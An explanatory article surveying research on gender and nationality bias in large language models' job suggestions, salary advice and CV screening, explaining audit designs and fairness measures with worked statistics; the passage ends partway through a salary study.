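# Gender and nationality bias in large language models: job suggestions, salary advice, CV screening and family roles

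## What counts as bias in a model's answer, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large amounts of text to predict and generate more of it. People ask them which jobs to apply for and what salary to request, and some employers use them to sort applications. In the loosest sense, a model shows gender or nationality bias when its answer changes because the person in the request is a woman rather than a man, or comes from Mexico rather than Canada, while everything else stays the same. Whether such a change is unfair is harder to say. Researchers judge answers by different standards, which explains some of their disagreements about whom the models favour.

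### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct word would have scored a little higher. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does nothing else. If "he" follows "the surgeon" more often than "she" does in the training text, the model gives "he" a higher probability, even though nobody wrote a rule about surgeons or nurses.

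Post-training makes the base model follow instructions and behave as its developer wishes. Developers also use it to steer models away from prejudiced content. A gap between men and women in the finished model's answers may therefore come from the text the base model learned from, from post-training, or from both. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows the process stage by stage in OLMo 3, which is possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model's intermediate versions. In post-training, OLMo 3 learns first from about 2.1 million examples of instructions with responses, then from pairs of answers in which one counts as better, and finally from tasks whose solutions a program can check.

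The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the software draws each word at random according to probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely word. Comparing one reply about a woman with one about a man is therefore very weak evidence, and auditors have to ask many times. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) set the temperature at 0.8 and put each version of their question to the model 50 times. Gadhia and colleagues used four temperatures and collected 19,200 short stories about fictional workers. Auditors can instead set the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely word, and vary the material. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with applications to about 6,000 real job postings, and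 compared 48,048 male and female pairs for each model.

Researchers were studying the problem before chatbots, at first in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues put their finding in the title of a 2016 paper, *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?* According to Salinas and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2021 that GPT-2, an early text generator, predicted different jobs for different demographic groups, in line with patterns in US labour data.

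### From matched CVs to the counterfactual audit

Social scientists first faced this measurement problem when studying human employers. If a firm hires fewer women than men, the women who applied may have had different experience, and the researcher seldom sees everything the employer saw. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. Riach and Rich, in *Correspondence Tests*, credit the method to Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke, who in England in 1969 answered job advertisements with matched applications under names such as John Robinson and Santokh Singh. Applicants with Anglo-Saxon names were twice as likely to be invited to an interview as those with Indian names. The applications also gave a date of arrival in Britain, so the study tested the effect of migrant origin as well as race. Riach and Rich used the method to study gender in Melbourne in the 1980s.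 They found that employers invited men 13% more often than women for work as computer analyst programmers and 23% more often for gardening, but found no significant difference in the other five occupations.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for racial bias by sending 4,870 CVs with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American-sounding names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Their gender results show how an average can hide differences between companies. They found no significant overall difference in how often men and women heard back,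 but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

In a counterfactual audit, the auditor gives a model the employer's role, sends it requests that are identical except for a demographic cue, and compares the answers. This experiment is cleaner in one respect than the earlier studies of human employers, which had to use similar applications because an employer would notice receiving the same CV twice. A model that handles each request separately can receive exactly the same CV under two names.

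Salinas and colleagues based their audit on a template message about a friend who has just lost a job, needs suggestions, and will have to return to a certain country unless they find work. The pronoun and the country varied. The team collected 6,000 answers per model, covering 20 countries, two genders and three wordings, with 50 repetitions of each combination. They also asked a version without a country as a baseline. They then sorted thousands of distinct job titles into clusters of similar work and compared how often each cluster came up for each group. The gap is the difference in average outcome between two groups.

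Using real documents makes a test more realistic but takes more work. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 applications for teaching posts in Texas, each with a CV and an interview transcript. They first compared the models' ratings of the real men and women, but could conclude little because the women might have been better candidates. They then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, by changing names, titles and pronouns and removing remarks that could reveal the applicant's original identity, such as a mention of a husband. The models rated each version from 1 to 5. Separately, the team asked the models to state the applicant's gender and race, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Other audits would benefit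 from the same check, because a model that misses the cues will appear unbiased.

### Explicit and implicit cues

A prompt can state a person's gender or nationality outright (an explicit cue) or imply it through a first name, a pronoun or a style of writing (an implicit cue). *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds with the same questions, one of which asks what starting salary to request for a software job in Seattle. A note above the question states the user's gender or race in one condition and gives only a first name in another. Earlier conversations can also serve as cues. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses conversation histories taken from real people and from model-written text.

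Explicit cues are unambiguous, but few applicants state their gender outright. Names are more natural but less reliable. People do not always read a distinctive name as the researcher intends, and *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adds that the signal varies between languages and over time. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested their names on passers-by in Chicago and dropped a few, including Maurice and Jerome, that birth records identified as African-American but the public did not. A name can also suggest social class. Riach and Rich think the problem is less serious for names such as Patel, Nguyen or Papadopoulos, which are common in their communities and widely recognised. Even these names indicate where a family came from, not citizenship, so an audit that uses surnames to study "nationality" is strictly a study of perceived origin.

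Measured bias depends a good deal on how the test is designed. Tonneau and colleagues found that differences between groups changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the cue used to indicate the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking for ratings rather than rankings had effects comparable in size to those of demographics.

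### Three yardsticks

Whether a gap found in an audit counts as bias depends on what the answers should have looked like. Salinas and colleagues use statistical parity, under which every group should receive the same distribution of answers. They argue that a model should not infer skills from gender or nationality. Other researchers compare a model's output with labour statistics to check whether women make up the same share of engineers in both. When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also test whether the model is equally accurate for each group. For example, a program that sorts biographies by occupation should recognise male and female surgeons at the same rate, and the difference between the two rates is the equal-opportunity gap.

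Matching the workforce and satisfying statistical parity can require different answers, as surgery shows. Women made up 25.9% of US surgeons in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose a model advises 1,000 male and 1,000 female students with identical school records, and suggests surgery to 74 of the men and 26 of the women. Its suggestions match the workforce almost exactly but fail statistical parity badly. If it suggests surgery to 50 of each, it satisfies parity, but women's share of the suggestions is 24 points higher than their share of surgeons.

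Suppose a model reads the biographies of 740 male and 260 female surgeons and correctly identifies the occupation of 90% of the men and 75% of the women. Women are then 195 of the 861 people it labels as surgeons, or 22.6%, which looks fairly close to the workforce figure, but the equal-opportunity gap between the two recognition rates is 15 points. A model that recognised 90% of both groups would close that gap and still label 666 men and only 234 women as surgeons.

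None of the three is right for every purpose. Under strict parity, a model would be biased if it mentioned visa rules to a foreign applicant but not to a citizen, though doing so may be good advice. Agreement with labour statistics takes the present workforce as the norm, including whatever discrimination shaped it, and US figures are of little use for judging answers about Lagos or Seoul. Gadhia and colleagues therefore treat the official numbers as a reference point, not a target.

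Comparing models' answers with labour statistics also gives mixed results. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of model-written personas in 41 occupations, reports that models exaggerate the existing gender split, with too few women in male-dominated jobs and too many in female-dominated ones. But in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which had models write stories about workers in 106 occupations, women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five. Both results can be true, since the studies used different tasks and models.

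Researchers commonly separate representational harm, which lies in how a text portrays a group, from allocative harm, in which somebody loses a job, an interview or money. A story in which every nurse is a woman and every mechanic a man causes representational harm by reinforcing a stereotype, while a screening tool that rejects a CV because of the name at the top causes allocative harm. Gadhia and colleagues measure the former by scoring stories for sentiment and for "regard", meaning how favourably the text presents a person's social standing, whereas Gao and colleagues measure the latter by counting callbacks. Neither measure can replace the other, since a model could describe women more warmly than men and still recommend lower pay for them. Job suggestions fall between the two kinds of harm, because a list that points women towards secretarial work stereotypes them but affects their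 employment only if a reader acts on it.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and asks whether to interview each applicant.

| | Passes as a woman's | Fails as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as a man's** | 390 | 60 |
| **Fails as a man's** | 40 | 510 |

As men's, 450 CVs pass (45%). As women's, 430 do (43%). The gap is 2 percentage points in favour of men.

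Could that be luck? The 900 CVs with the same result both times hold no information about which gender does better. That leaves 100 on which the name coincided with a different outcome. If gender made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall one way as the other, and the auditor would expect about 50 on each side. McNemar's test measures the departure from an even split by squaring the difference between the two counts and dividing by their sum:

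(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 400 / 100 = 4

If gender made no difference, a value of 4 or more would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.046), just under the customary threshold of 0.05. In a similar count of their job advertisements, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 111 employers favoured the White applicants, 46 favoured the African-American ones, and the rest treated them equally.

This result depends heavily on the pairing. If the 45% and the 43% had come from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, p would have been about 0.37, far from statistically significant. Even with pairing, the evidence is weak. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. On these numbers it gives a statistic of 3.61 and a p of about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from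 almost zero to almost 4 percentage points. With 48,048 pairs and the same proportions, the uncorrected statistic would be about 192, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

A gap can have a small p-value and still be small, so its size has to be measured separately. One measure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish it, and a US federal rule of thumb treats 80% or less as a warning sign. In this example the ratio is 43/45, or 96%. Studies also often use odds ratios and Cohen's d. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so 1 means no difference. Here the men's odds are 450 to 550 and the women's are 430 to 570, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.08. Cohen's d is used for scores rather than yes-or-no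 decisions, and is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Gaebler and colleagues report their rating gaps on a similar scale.

Forty of the CVs passed only under a woman's name, so the result doesn't mean that the model rejects women across the board either. If the temperature was above zero, some of the 100 split decisions may be random variation, which the auditor can check by sending the same CV twice under the same name. An auditor who tests 14 fair models at the 5% level also has roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm, so Gao and colleagues check their results against a stricter threshold of 0.0036.

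A bias figure also applies only to the names, prompt and date used in the test. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the audit over 13 months. Only one of the original models was still available under the same name a year later, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

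## Do the jobs a model suggests change with nationality and gender?

The jobs that models suggested in 2023 changed with both nationality and gender, and drastically for one nationality. Gender seems to affect the suggestions of later models less, though the main test of a newer model was too small to detect much, and hardly anyone has tested nationality on recent models. Much of the research builds on a message in which Salinas and colleagues asked models to suggest jobs for a laid-off friend, so the details of that message matter.

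### The friend who may have to go back

All three wordings of the message place the friend in the United States, and the third adds that the friend aims to stay there. The message ends with an instruction to list each job with its average yearly pay. It leaves out the friend's education, previous work and immigration status, so the model has to guess these details or answer without them.

The team sent the prompt to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to LLaMA 65B, a base model that Meta released in February 2023. For the nationalities, they asked ChatGPT for a list of common ones, and it gave twenty, none of them African. The list included the United States, but the team used the prompt with no country to represent it, so only 19 countries appear in the prompts. ChatGPT's answers contained 614 distinct job titles. LLaMA's contained 6,106, including "Bed Warmer" and "Arabian Princess".

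In all three wordings, fewer than 15% of ChatGPT's answers for Mexicans included work in software engineering or quality assurance. For every other nationality, the figure was above 90% in two of the three. The pay of the suggested jobs followed the same pattern. The table gives the median pay for some of the countries, in thousands of dollars a year. These are the models' estimates of what the jobs pay, not advice on what salary to ask for.

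| Country named | ChatGPT, "he" | ChatGPT, "she" | LLaMA, "he" | LLaMA, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 45 | 59 | 56 |
| Mexico | 30 | 29 | 45 | 43 |
| Japan | 87 | 85 | 58 | 60 |
| Pakistan | 88 | 89 | 62 | 66 |
| Spain | 89 | 89 | 67 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 90 | 106 | 62 | 62 |
| Switzerland | 106 | 105 | 67 | 53 |

With ChatGPT, the median salary for every named country except Mexico is between $85,000 and $106,000. A few rich countries are at the top of that range, but the order doesn't closely follow wealth, since Pakistanis got practically the same figure as Spaniards. China, Italy, Jordan, Portugal and Spain all have a median of exactly $89,000 for both men and women. It looks as if ChatGPT had one list of jobs for foreigners in general and another for Mexicans. Mexico also came last with LLaMA, by a smaller margin. Salinas and colleagues connect the result with a long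 history of discrimination against Mexican Americans and with hostile coverage in the news and social media used to train such models. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment did not examine the training text.

Gender made a smaller difference than nationality. Both models suggested assistant, associate and administrative jobs more often to women, and work as an electrician, mechanic, plumber or welder more often to men. ChatGPT's gender gap for driving, warehouse, labouring and delivery work exceeded 20 percentage points in two of the three prompt wordings, while LLaMA's largest gap for any group of jobs was under 10 points. Software engineering was about equally common for men and women from most countries, but for Mexicans, ChatGPT suggested it mainly to women, and in some wordings only to them. This is technically an intersectional bias, but it is based on only a handful of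 replies, because software work appeared in fewer than 15 of every 100 answers about Mexicans.

The team then compared the suggestions with US labour statistics for 2021, using only job titles that matched the official ones exactly. ChatGPT tended to suggest male-majority occupations more often to men and female-majority occupations more often to women. LLaMA mostly did the same, but suggested police officer and engineer slightly more often to women. Neither model reproduced the full pay gap between men and women, and ChatGPT's pay estimates for the two were almost equal. These gender differences in the suggestions count as bias under statistical parity, but many of the same answers would pass an audit based on the labour statistics.

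### A low-paid baseline

Salinas and colleagues expected the baseline answers, which named no country, to resemble an average of the others. With ChatGPT, the baseline salaries (first row of the table) were instead close to those for Mexico, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. With the third wording, nearly every baseline answer included retail work, compared with at most 61% for any named nationality. Relative to the baseline, naming a man's country lowered the salary by about $3,000 if he was Mexican and raised it by $55,000 if he was Pakistani.

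The baseline, however, omits not only the country but also the threat of having to leave and any mention of the United States. Salinas and colleagues attribute the odd baseline to these differences in wording. A more specific reason may be that someone who must leave the United States on losing a job sounds like the holder of a work visa, and the best-known American work visa, the H-1B, is for jobs that normally require a degree. ChatGPT may have inferred a software engineer from the visa problem, but a different sort of migrant when the country was Mexico. An auditor could test this by keeping the threat and removing the country ("will have to go back home"), or by keeping the country and making the friend an American citizen.

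This objection does not undermine the comparison between named countries, because those messages differ by a single word. Changing "Spain" to "Mexico" lowered the median by about $60,000. If ChatGPT was inferring immigration status, it did so from nationality. It is doubtful that this result shows ChatGPT gives Mexicans worse suggestions than Americans, or that it does so when nobody is facing a forced return.

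Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar (2024), in *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers*, used a message that states the user's migration status more explicitly. The user is a newcomer to Canada from a named country, has five years of work experience, and asks what jobs are available. They asked GPT-3.5 this for five poorer countries (the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela) and five richer ones (New Zealand, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States), then looked up the median pay of each suggested job on the recruitment site Glassdoor. The average was $46,000 for the poorer countries and $66,000 for the richer ones. GPT-3.5 suggested "Administrative Assistant" for all five poorer countries. It suggested "Software Developer" for three of the richer countries and none of the poorer ones. In health care, it suggested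 jobs such as nursing assistant for the poorer countries and nurse for the richer ones.

So a nationality effect appeared even when everyone was described as a newcomer. This time the results split between richer and poorer countries, which had not happened with the prompt about a laid-off friend. The sample is tiny, with forty job titles per group, or eight per country. Each country's titles apparently came from a single reply, and GPT-3.5 might have given a different list if asked again. The team also trimmed longer lists by dropping the best- or worst-paid jobs.

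### More countries, more pronouns, three languages

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) reused the three prompt wordings but expanded almost everything else. They used 25 countries of origin, this time including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Morocco and South Africa, and four sets of pronouns: "he", "she", singular "they" and the newer "xe". They wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German, and placed the friend in the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Mexico or Germany. They repeated each combination 50 times, for a total of 300,000 prompts.

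All five models are small and belong to or derive from Meta's Llama family. Llama2 and Llama3 are base models, and Alpaca and Llama3-Instruct are their instruction-tuned (post-trained) counterparts. Latxa is a version of Llama2 with extra training on Basque, a language without grammatical gender. Another model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 official US occupational categories and agreed with human judges on 87.6% of a sample of 250.

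To put a number on bias, the team measured how far the suggestions were from a perfectly even split. Take one occupational category and let p be the share of its suggestions that went to each pronoun set. An even split gives each of the four a share u of 0.25. The first measure, the L2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two:

L2 = √ Σ (p − u)²

The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares both sets of shares with their midpoint m, which is (p + u)/2:

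JSD = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ u log(u/m)

Both measures are zero for an even split. If "he" receives 40% of the suggestions in a category and the other three receive 20% each, the L2 norm is about 0.17 and the divergence (using base-2 logarithms) is about 0.02. If "he" receives everything, they rise to 0.87 and 0.55. Squaring makes the L2 norm especially sensitive to one very large share. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues chose the divergence to show how unevenness is spread over the categories, but the two measures ranked the results almost identically (a rank correlation above 0.99), so the divergence adds little information.

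An even split is a debatable ideal. The team points out that a society may need fewer architects than teachers, and that the best reply might be to ask about the friend's qualifications. An even split is easier to defend as a standard for pronouns within one job category than for the categories themselves.

By these measures, Llama3-Instruct was the least biased model for gender, country and the two combined. It suggested some occupations far more often than others, but the mix of pronouns hardly varied within each occupation, and no country dominated any category. Much of the food preparation and serving work that Llama2 suggested was for people from Japan and Mexico. In several cases, the models disproportionately suggested service and low-prestige work to people from countries such as Colombia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Changing the friend's host country affected the results,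 but in no consistent direction.

The most surprising gender result came from Latxa. The researchers expected the suggestions of a model trained in Basque to depend less on gender, but Latxa suggested "manager" and "engineer" mostly for "he" and "waitress" and "cleaner" mostly for "she". When the friend was in the United States, its bias scores were up to four times those of Llama2. This is little evidence about the effect of Basque, because Latxa was first trained mostly on English and the team prompted it only in English.

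Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues focus mainly on combinations of gender and country. Latxa and Llama3 often suggested low-status, stereotypically female jobs to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and high-status jobs to men from Western countries. Even for Canadians, Latxa linked "he" with project management and "she" with caregiving and cleaning. The researchers found such patterns in models that looked fairly balanced on gender or country alone. This can happen when opposite gender gaps in different countries cancel out. Suppose a model suggests engineering to 30 Canadian men, 10 Canadian women, 10 Moroccan men and 30 Moroccan women. Men and women receive 40 suggestions each, as do Canadians and Moroccans, but Canadian women receive only a third as many as Canadian men.

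### Do too few suggestions make a model look biased?

Base models often fail to answer questions, which weakens the comparison with instruction-tuned models. In English, Llama3 produced 7,837 job suggestions and Llama3-Instruct produced 281,124, about 36 times as many. Small samples vary more by chance, so even a model with no preferences would show an uneven split if it named few jobs.

If an unbiased model makes n suggestions in a category, spread over k groups, chance alone produces an average squared L2 distance of (1 − 1/k)/n from an even split. Llama3's English total averages about 356 suggestions per category, and Llama3-Instruct's about 12,800. With 25 countries, chance would then give typical L2 distances of 0.052 and 0.009, so Llama3 would look six times as biased as Llama3-Instruct even if both were unbiased. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where the effect of chance is inversely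 proportional to n, the factor is about 36.

The small number of suggestions affects the intersectional results most. Twenty-five countries, four pronoun sets and 22 categories make 2,200 combinations, so Llama3 has on average only three to four English suggestions for each. About 60 combinations would be empty by chance even if all were equally likely. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues mention the difference in totals and run significance tests, but these tests do not remove the inflation from the distance measure. The remedy would be to measure bias in a random sample of 7,837 Llama3-Instruct suggestions, matching Llama3's total.

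The number of suggestions may also partly explain the effect of prompt language. The researchers found less bias in Spanish than in English or German, and suggest that the models may pay less attention to pronouns in Spanish because speakers often leave them out. But Llama3 also made 44,910 suggestions in Spanish, nearly six times its English total, which by itself would lower its score.

The number of suggestions each model made cannot explain all of the difference. Llama3-Instruct was also more balanced in Spanish, where it made fewer suggestions than in English. Every model except Llama3 produced at least 57,000 suggestions in English, and at that volume chance would not leave whole categories nearly without women, as happened with Latxa. It is reasonable to believe that the instruction-tuned models were less biased on this task, but the size of the difference is unclear, and the English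 figures for Llama3 probably exaggerate it.

### GPT-5 and the Italian graduates

*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model for gender differences on a much smaller scale. The team, at the Politecnico di Torino, invented 24 Italian graduates under 35, twelve women and twelve men. Each profile stated gender, age, nationality, a broad field of experience (cognitive, socio-relational or technical) and whether the person was junior or senior. In August and September 2025, the team gave each profile to GPT-5 three times through the ordinary ChatGPT website, asking for an ideal job, its industry and three adjectives for the candidate.

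The jobs GPT-5 suggested for women and men barely differed. It suggested human resources work five times for women and once for men, and operations, technical or manufacturing work three times for women and six times for men. It suggested product, data and research jobs twelve times for each gender. Differences of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.27 for job titles and 0.38 for industries).

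The adjectives GPT-5 used for women and men did differ (p = 0.002). It gave women more words that the researchers classed as relational or emotional, such as "empathetic" and "supportive" (27, against 11 for men). It gave men more words about leadership and influence (25, against 13 for women) and about practicality and reliability (37 against 21). The two groups had the same mix of fields and seniority, so GPT-5 had little besides gender on which to base these differences.

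Neither result is as firm as its p-value suggests. The comparison that found no significant difference had only 36 answers for each gender, so it was likely to detect a difference in a common category only if that difference was about 30 percentage points or more. It could easily have missed a gap like the one Salinas and colleagues found for driving and warehouse work. For the adjectives, the true p-value is probably higher than the one reported, because GPT-5 chose them in sets of three and saw each profile three times, so the 216 words are not independent observations.

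In a second experiment in *Gender bias and propagation of stereotypes in GenAI-assisted recruitment* (2026), Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues gave GPT-5 the text of 114 real LinkedIn job advertisements and asked it to describe the ideal candidate for each, with "female" and "male" as the only options for gender. It chose a man 81 times and a woman 33 times. It always chose a woman for human resources jobs and always chose a man for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs.

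Because the prompt made the model pick one gender for each advertisement, even a slight leaning would show up as an all-or-nothing split. GPT-5 still associated particular jobs with men or women, but the association had no detectable effect when a man or a woman asked for advice. The first experiment resembles someone asking ChatGPT for career ideas, while the second resembles a recruiter asking it to describe an ideal hire.

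### Nationality in advice on studying and moving

Studies of related kinds of advice give some idea of when nationality matters. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), Mao and Zhao asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as US immigration officers and choose between two applicants in each of 10,000 randomly generated pairs. The applicants' profiles differed in nine attributes, including education, profession, job experience and country of origin. Mao and Zhao took this design from an earlier experiment on human respondents by Hainmueller and Hopkins.

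Country of origin and gender were among the least influential of the nine attributes. The human respondents had marked down applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia, but the models did not. Mao and Zhao's estimates imply that the human respondents would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Indian about 35% of the time, and GPT-4 would do so about 59% of the time. GPT-4 would choose a Mexican over an otherwise identical Indian about 44% of the time, and a woman over an otherwise identical man about 63% of the time. A job contract mattered far more, and GPT-4 would almost always choose an applicant who had one over an applicant who still had to look for work.

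These profiles included detailed information about each applicant, whereas the description of the laid-off friend included no skills or history. Nationality may matter most when a model has no other information for guessing a person's occupation. That would also fit the small gender differences in the Turin profiles, which stated a field and a level of experience. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but an auditor could test it by adding a degree and a previous job to the friend's story.

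Mao and Zhao also interviewed the models, and stereotypes were more explicit in the answers. Both models gave Germany and France high ratings for their economies and schools, and suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. The 10,000 choices did not show the penalty that an auditor would have expected from the interviews alone.

Advice on where to study raises the opposite worry, that models take too little account of a person's origin. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend master's programmes to 360 imaginary students, covering every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. Depending on the model, between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. Shailya and colleagues count this as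 bias because the recommendations ignore distance, cost and good universities elsewhere. A model that recommended the same American universities to students of every nationality would, however, satisfy statistical parity. The recommended subjects followed gender stereotypes, with social sciences and development studies for women and engineering and computer science for men, which may affect their later jobs.

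The language of a question can also hint at where the asker is from. In *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet score universities, travel destinations and cities to move to, in six languages. The models tended to score a country's options higher in that country's language. GPT-3.5, for example, gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 out of 10 in Chinese. GPT-4 showed almost no such preference for American or British options in English, but still favoured Chinese options in Chinese by about half a point. Someone who asks in Korean where to move may therefore get advice that favours Korea, even without mentioning a nationality. Liu and colleagues did not vary the asker's nationality, so their results concern places more than people.

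Few researchers have tested whether models released in 2025 or 2026 suggest different jobs to people of different nationalities. The Turin profiles were all Italian, and the newest model in the 300,000-prompt study dates from 2024. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on nationality in job advice in November 2026, and the experiment it described was still the one with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA. In the closest recent test, models scored candidates instead of suggesting jobs. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) found no significant effect of Anglo, Latino or Arabic names in four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, but applicants from US universities scored about an eighth of a point out of ten higher than those from Latin American ones.

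## Do models recommend lower pay to women and migrants?

Several models have recommended lower pay to women than to men. Where researchers measured the gap in dollars across many answers, it was usually about 1% or less, and in some tests it favoured women. One study found that models recommended different pay to "expatriates" and "refugees" much more regularly than to men and women. Even small gaps could matter because so many people ask models about pay. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* reports that people in the United States alone send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, compensation or earnings.

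### Asking, offering and estimating

A job seeker may ask a model what salary to request, an employer may ask what to offer, and a writer or researcher may ask it to describe a typical worker, including their pay. These tasks are easy to confuse because each answer includes a dollar figure, but a fair answer to one may be a poor answer to another.

Male software developers in the United States earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, so an accurate estimate of a woman's earnings would be lower, but that doesn't mean she should ask for less. An opening request depends partly on what the job pays and partly on how hard to push, so unlike an estimate of earnings, it can't be checked against a pay table. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they often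 face discrimination when they push. This could justify advising a woman to ask for less, to avoid that discrimination, or for more, to leave room for the employer to bargain her down. An employer, however, should make the same offer to two candidates who differ only in gender.

### A first job at Google

In June 2024, Geiger and colleagues tested the first two tasks on four versions of ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of GPT-3.5. In the employee's prompt, a recent graduate about to join Google in the San Francisco Bay Area as a programme manager asks what salary to open with. In the employer's prompt, a hiring manager at Google asks what to offer the graduate. The team varied the pronouns ("he", "she", "they" or none), the university (50 options) and the degree subject (19 options), which made 7,600 different prompts across the two sides of the negotiation. They sent each prompt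 13 times to every model, or 98,800 prompts per model. The experiment cost $107.60.

When advising the employee, all four versions recommended higher salaries for "he" than for "she", by about $1,000 on average, or 1% of the salary. Most of the other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Average rise in recommended salary |
|---|---|
| "He" instead of "she" (employee's side) | about $1,000 |
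| Hogwarts instead of no university | $1,400 |
| Harvard, MIT, Stanford or Princeton instead of no university | $4,200 to $8,100, depending on version and university |
| Computer science instead of history | $18,500 |
| Employee's side instead of employer's side | $4,300 to $22,900, depending on version |
| GPT-4o instead of the oldest GPT-3.5 (employee's side) | $34,000 |

Claiming a degree from Hogwarts, the school of magic in the Harry Potter novels, raised a graduate's recommended salary more than being a man did. The last figure comes from the paper's tables, which are consistent with one another. The paper's text gives a rise of about $20,000, which would still be about twenty times the gender gap. At the time, users who ran out of their free GPT-4o allowance were switched to GPT-3.5, so they received much lower salary advice for the same question.

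The results for gender were different when the models advised employers. GPT-4 Turbo recommended practically the same offer for men and women. GPT-4o recommended offering women $551 more, although this difference missed the team's very strict significance threshold. When advising employees, GPT-4o recommended that women ask for $809 less than men. An auditor who tested only one side would therefore have found either a bias against women or a slight one in their favour, depending on the side.

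The graduate's message indicates gender with the sentence "My pronouns are", followed by the pronouns, which few people write when asking about pay. Leaving the sentence out often changed the answer more than switching from "he" to "she". GPT-4o recommended slightly higher pay to women who stated their pronouns than to graduates who stated none. The sentence evidently affects the answer in some way besides indicating gender, so it is hard to know what a gap of a few hundred dollars in the employee's results means.

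Medians can also be misleading because the models usually answer in steps of $5,000. An average gap of $809 could mean that about one answer in six moves up by one step. GPT-4o's median recommendation was $140,000 for "he" and $135,000 for "she". GPT-4 Turbo's median was the same for both, but its average gap was larger, at $1,324.

### A specialist in Denver

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) tests models beyond ChatGPT and adds ethnicity and migration. It lists five models but reports salary results for only four: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. It uses the fifth, a small Llama model, only to check the method of another experiment.

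In their prompt, a user applying for a junior or senior "specialist" job in Denver in 2024 asks what salary to request. The field is business administration, engineering, law, medicine or social sciences. The user also states one personal characteristic, such as being female, Hispanic or a refugee. The team asked for only a dollar figure and collected 30 answers for each combination.

The researchers then compared the answers for men and women, for each pair of four ethnic groups, and for each pair of three kinds of migrant (expatriate, migrant and refugee). This made ten comparisons per job, or 400 across ten jobs and four models. Of these, 111 (27.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. If the characteristics had made no difference, about 20 would have been significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. GPT-4o Mini had the fewest significant differences, with 21 in 100 comparisons,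 and Mixtral had the most, with 34.

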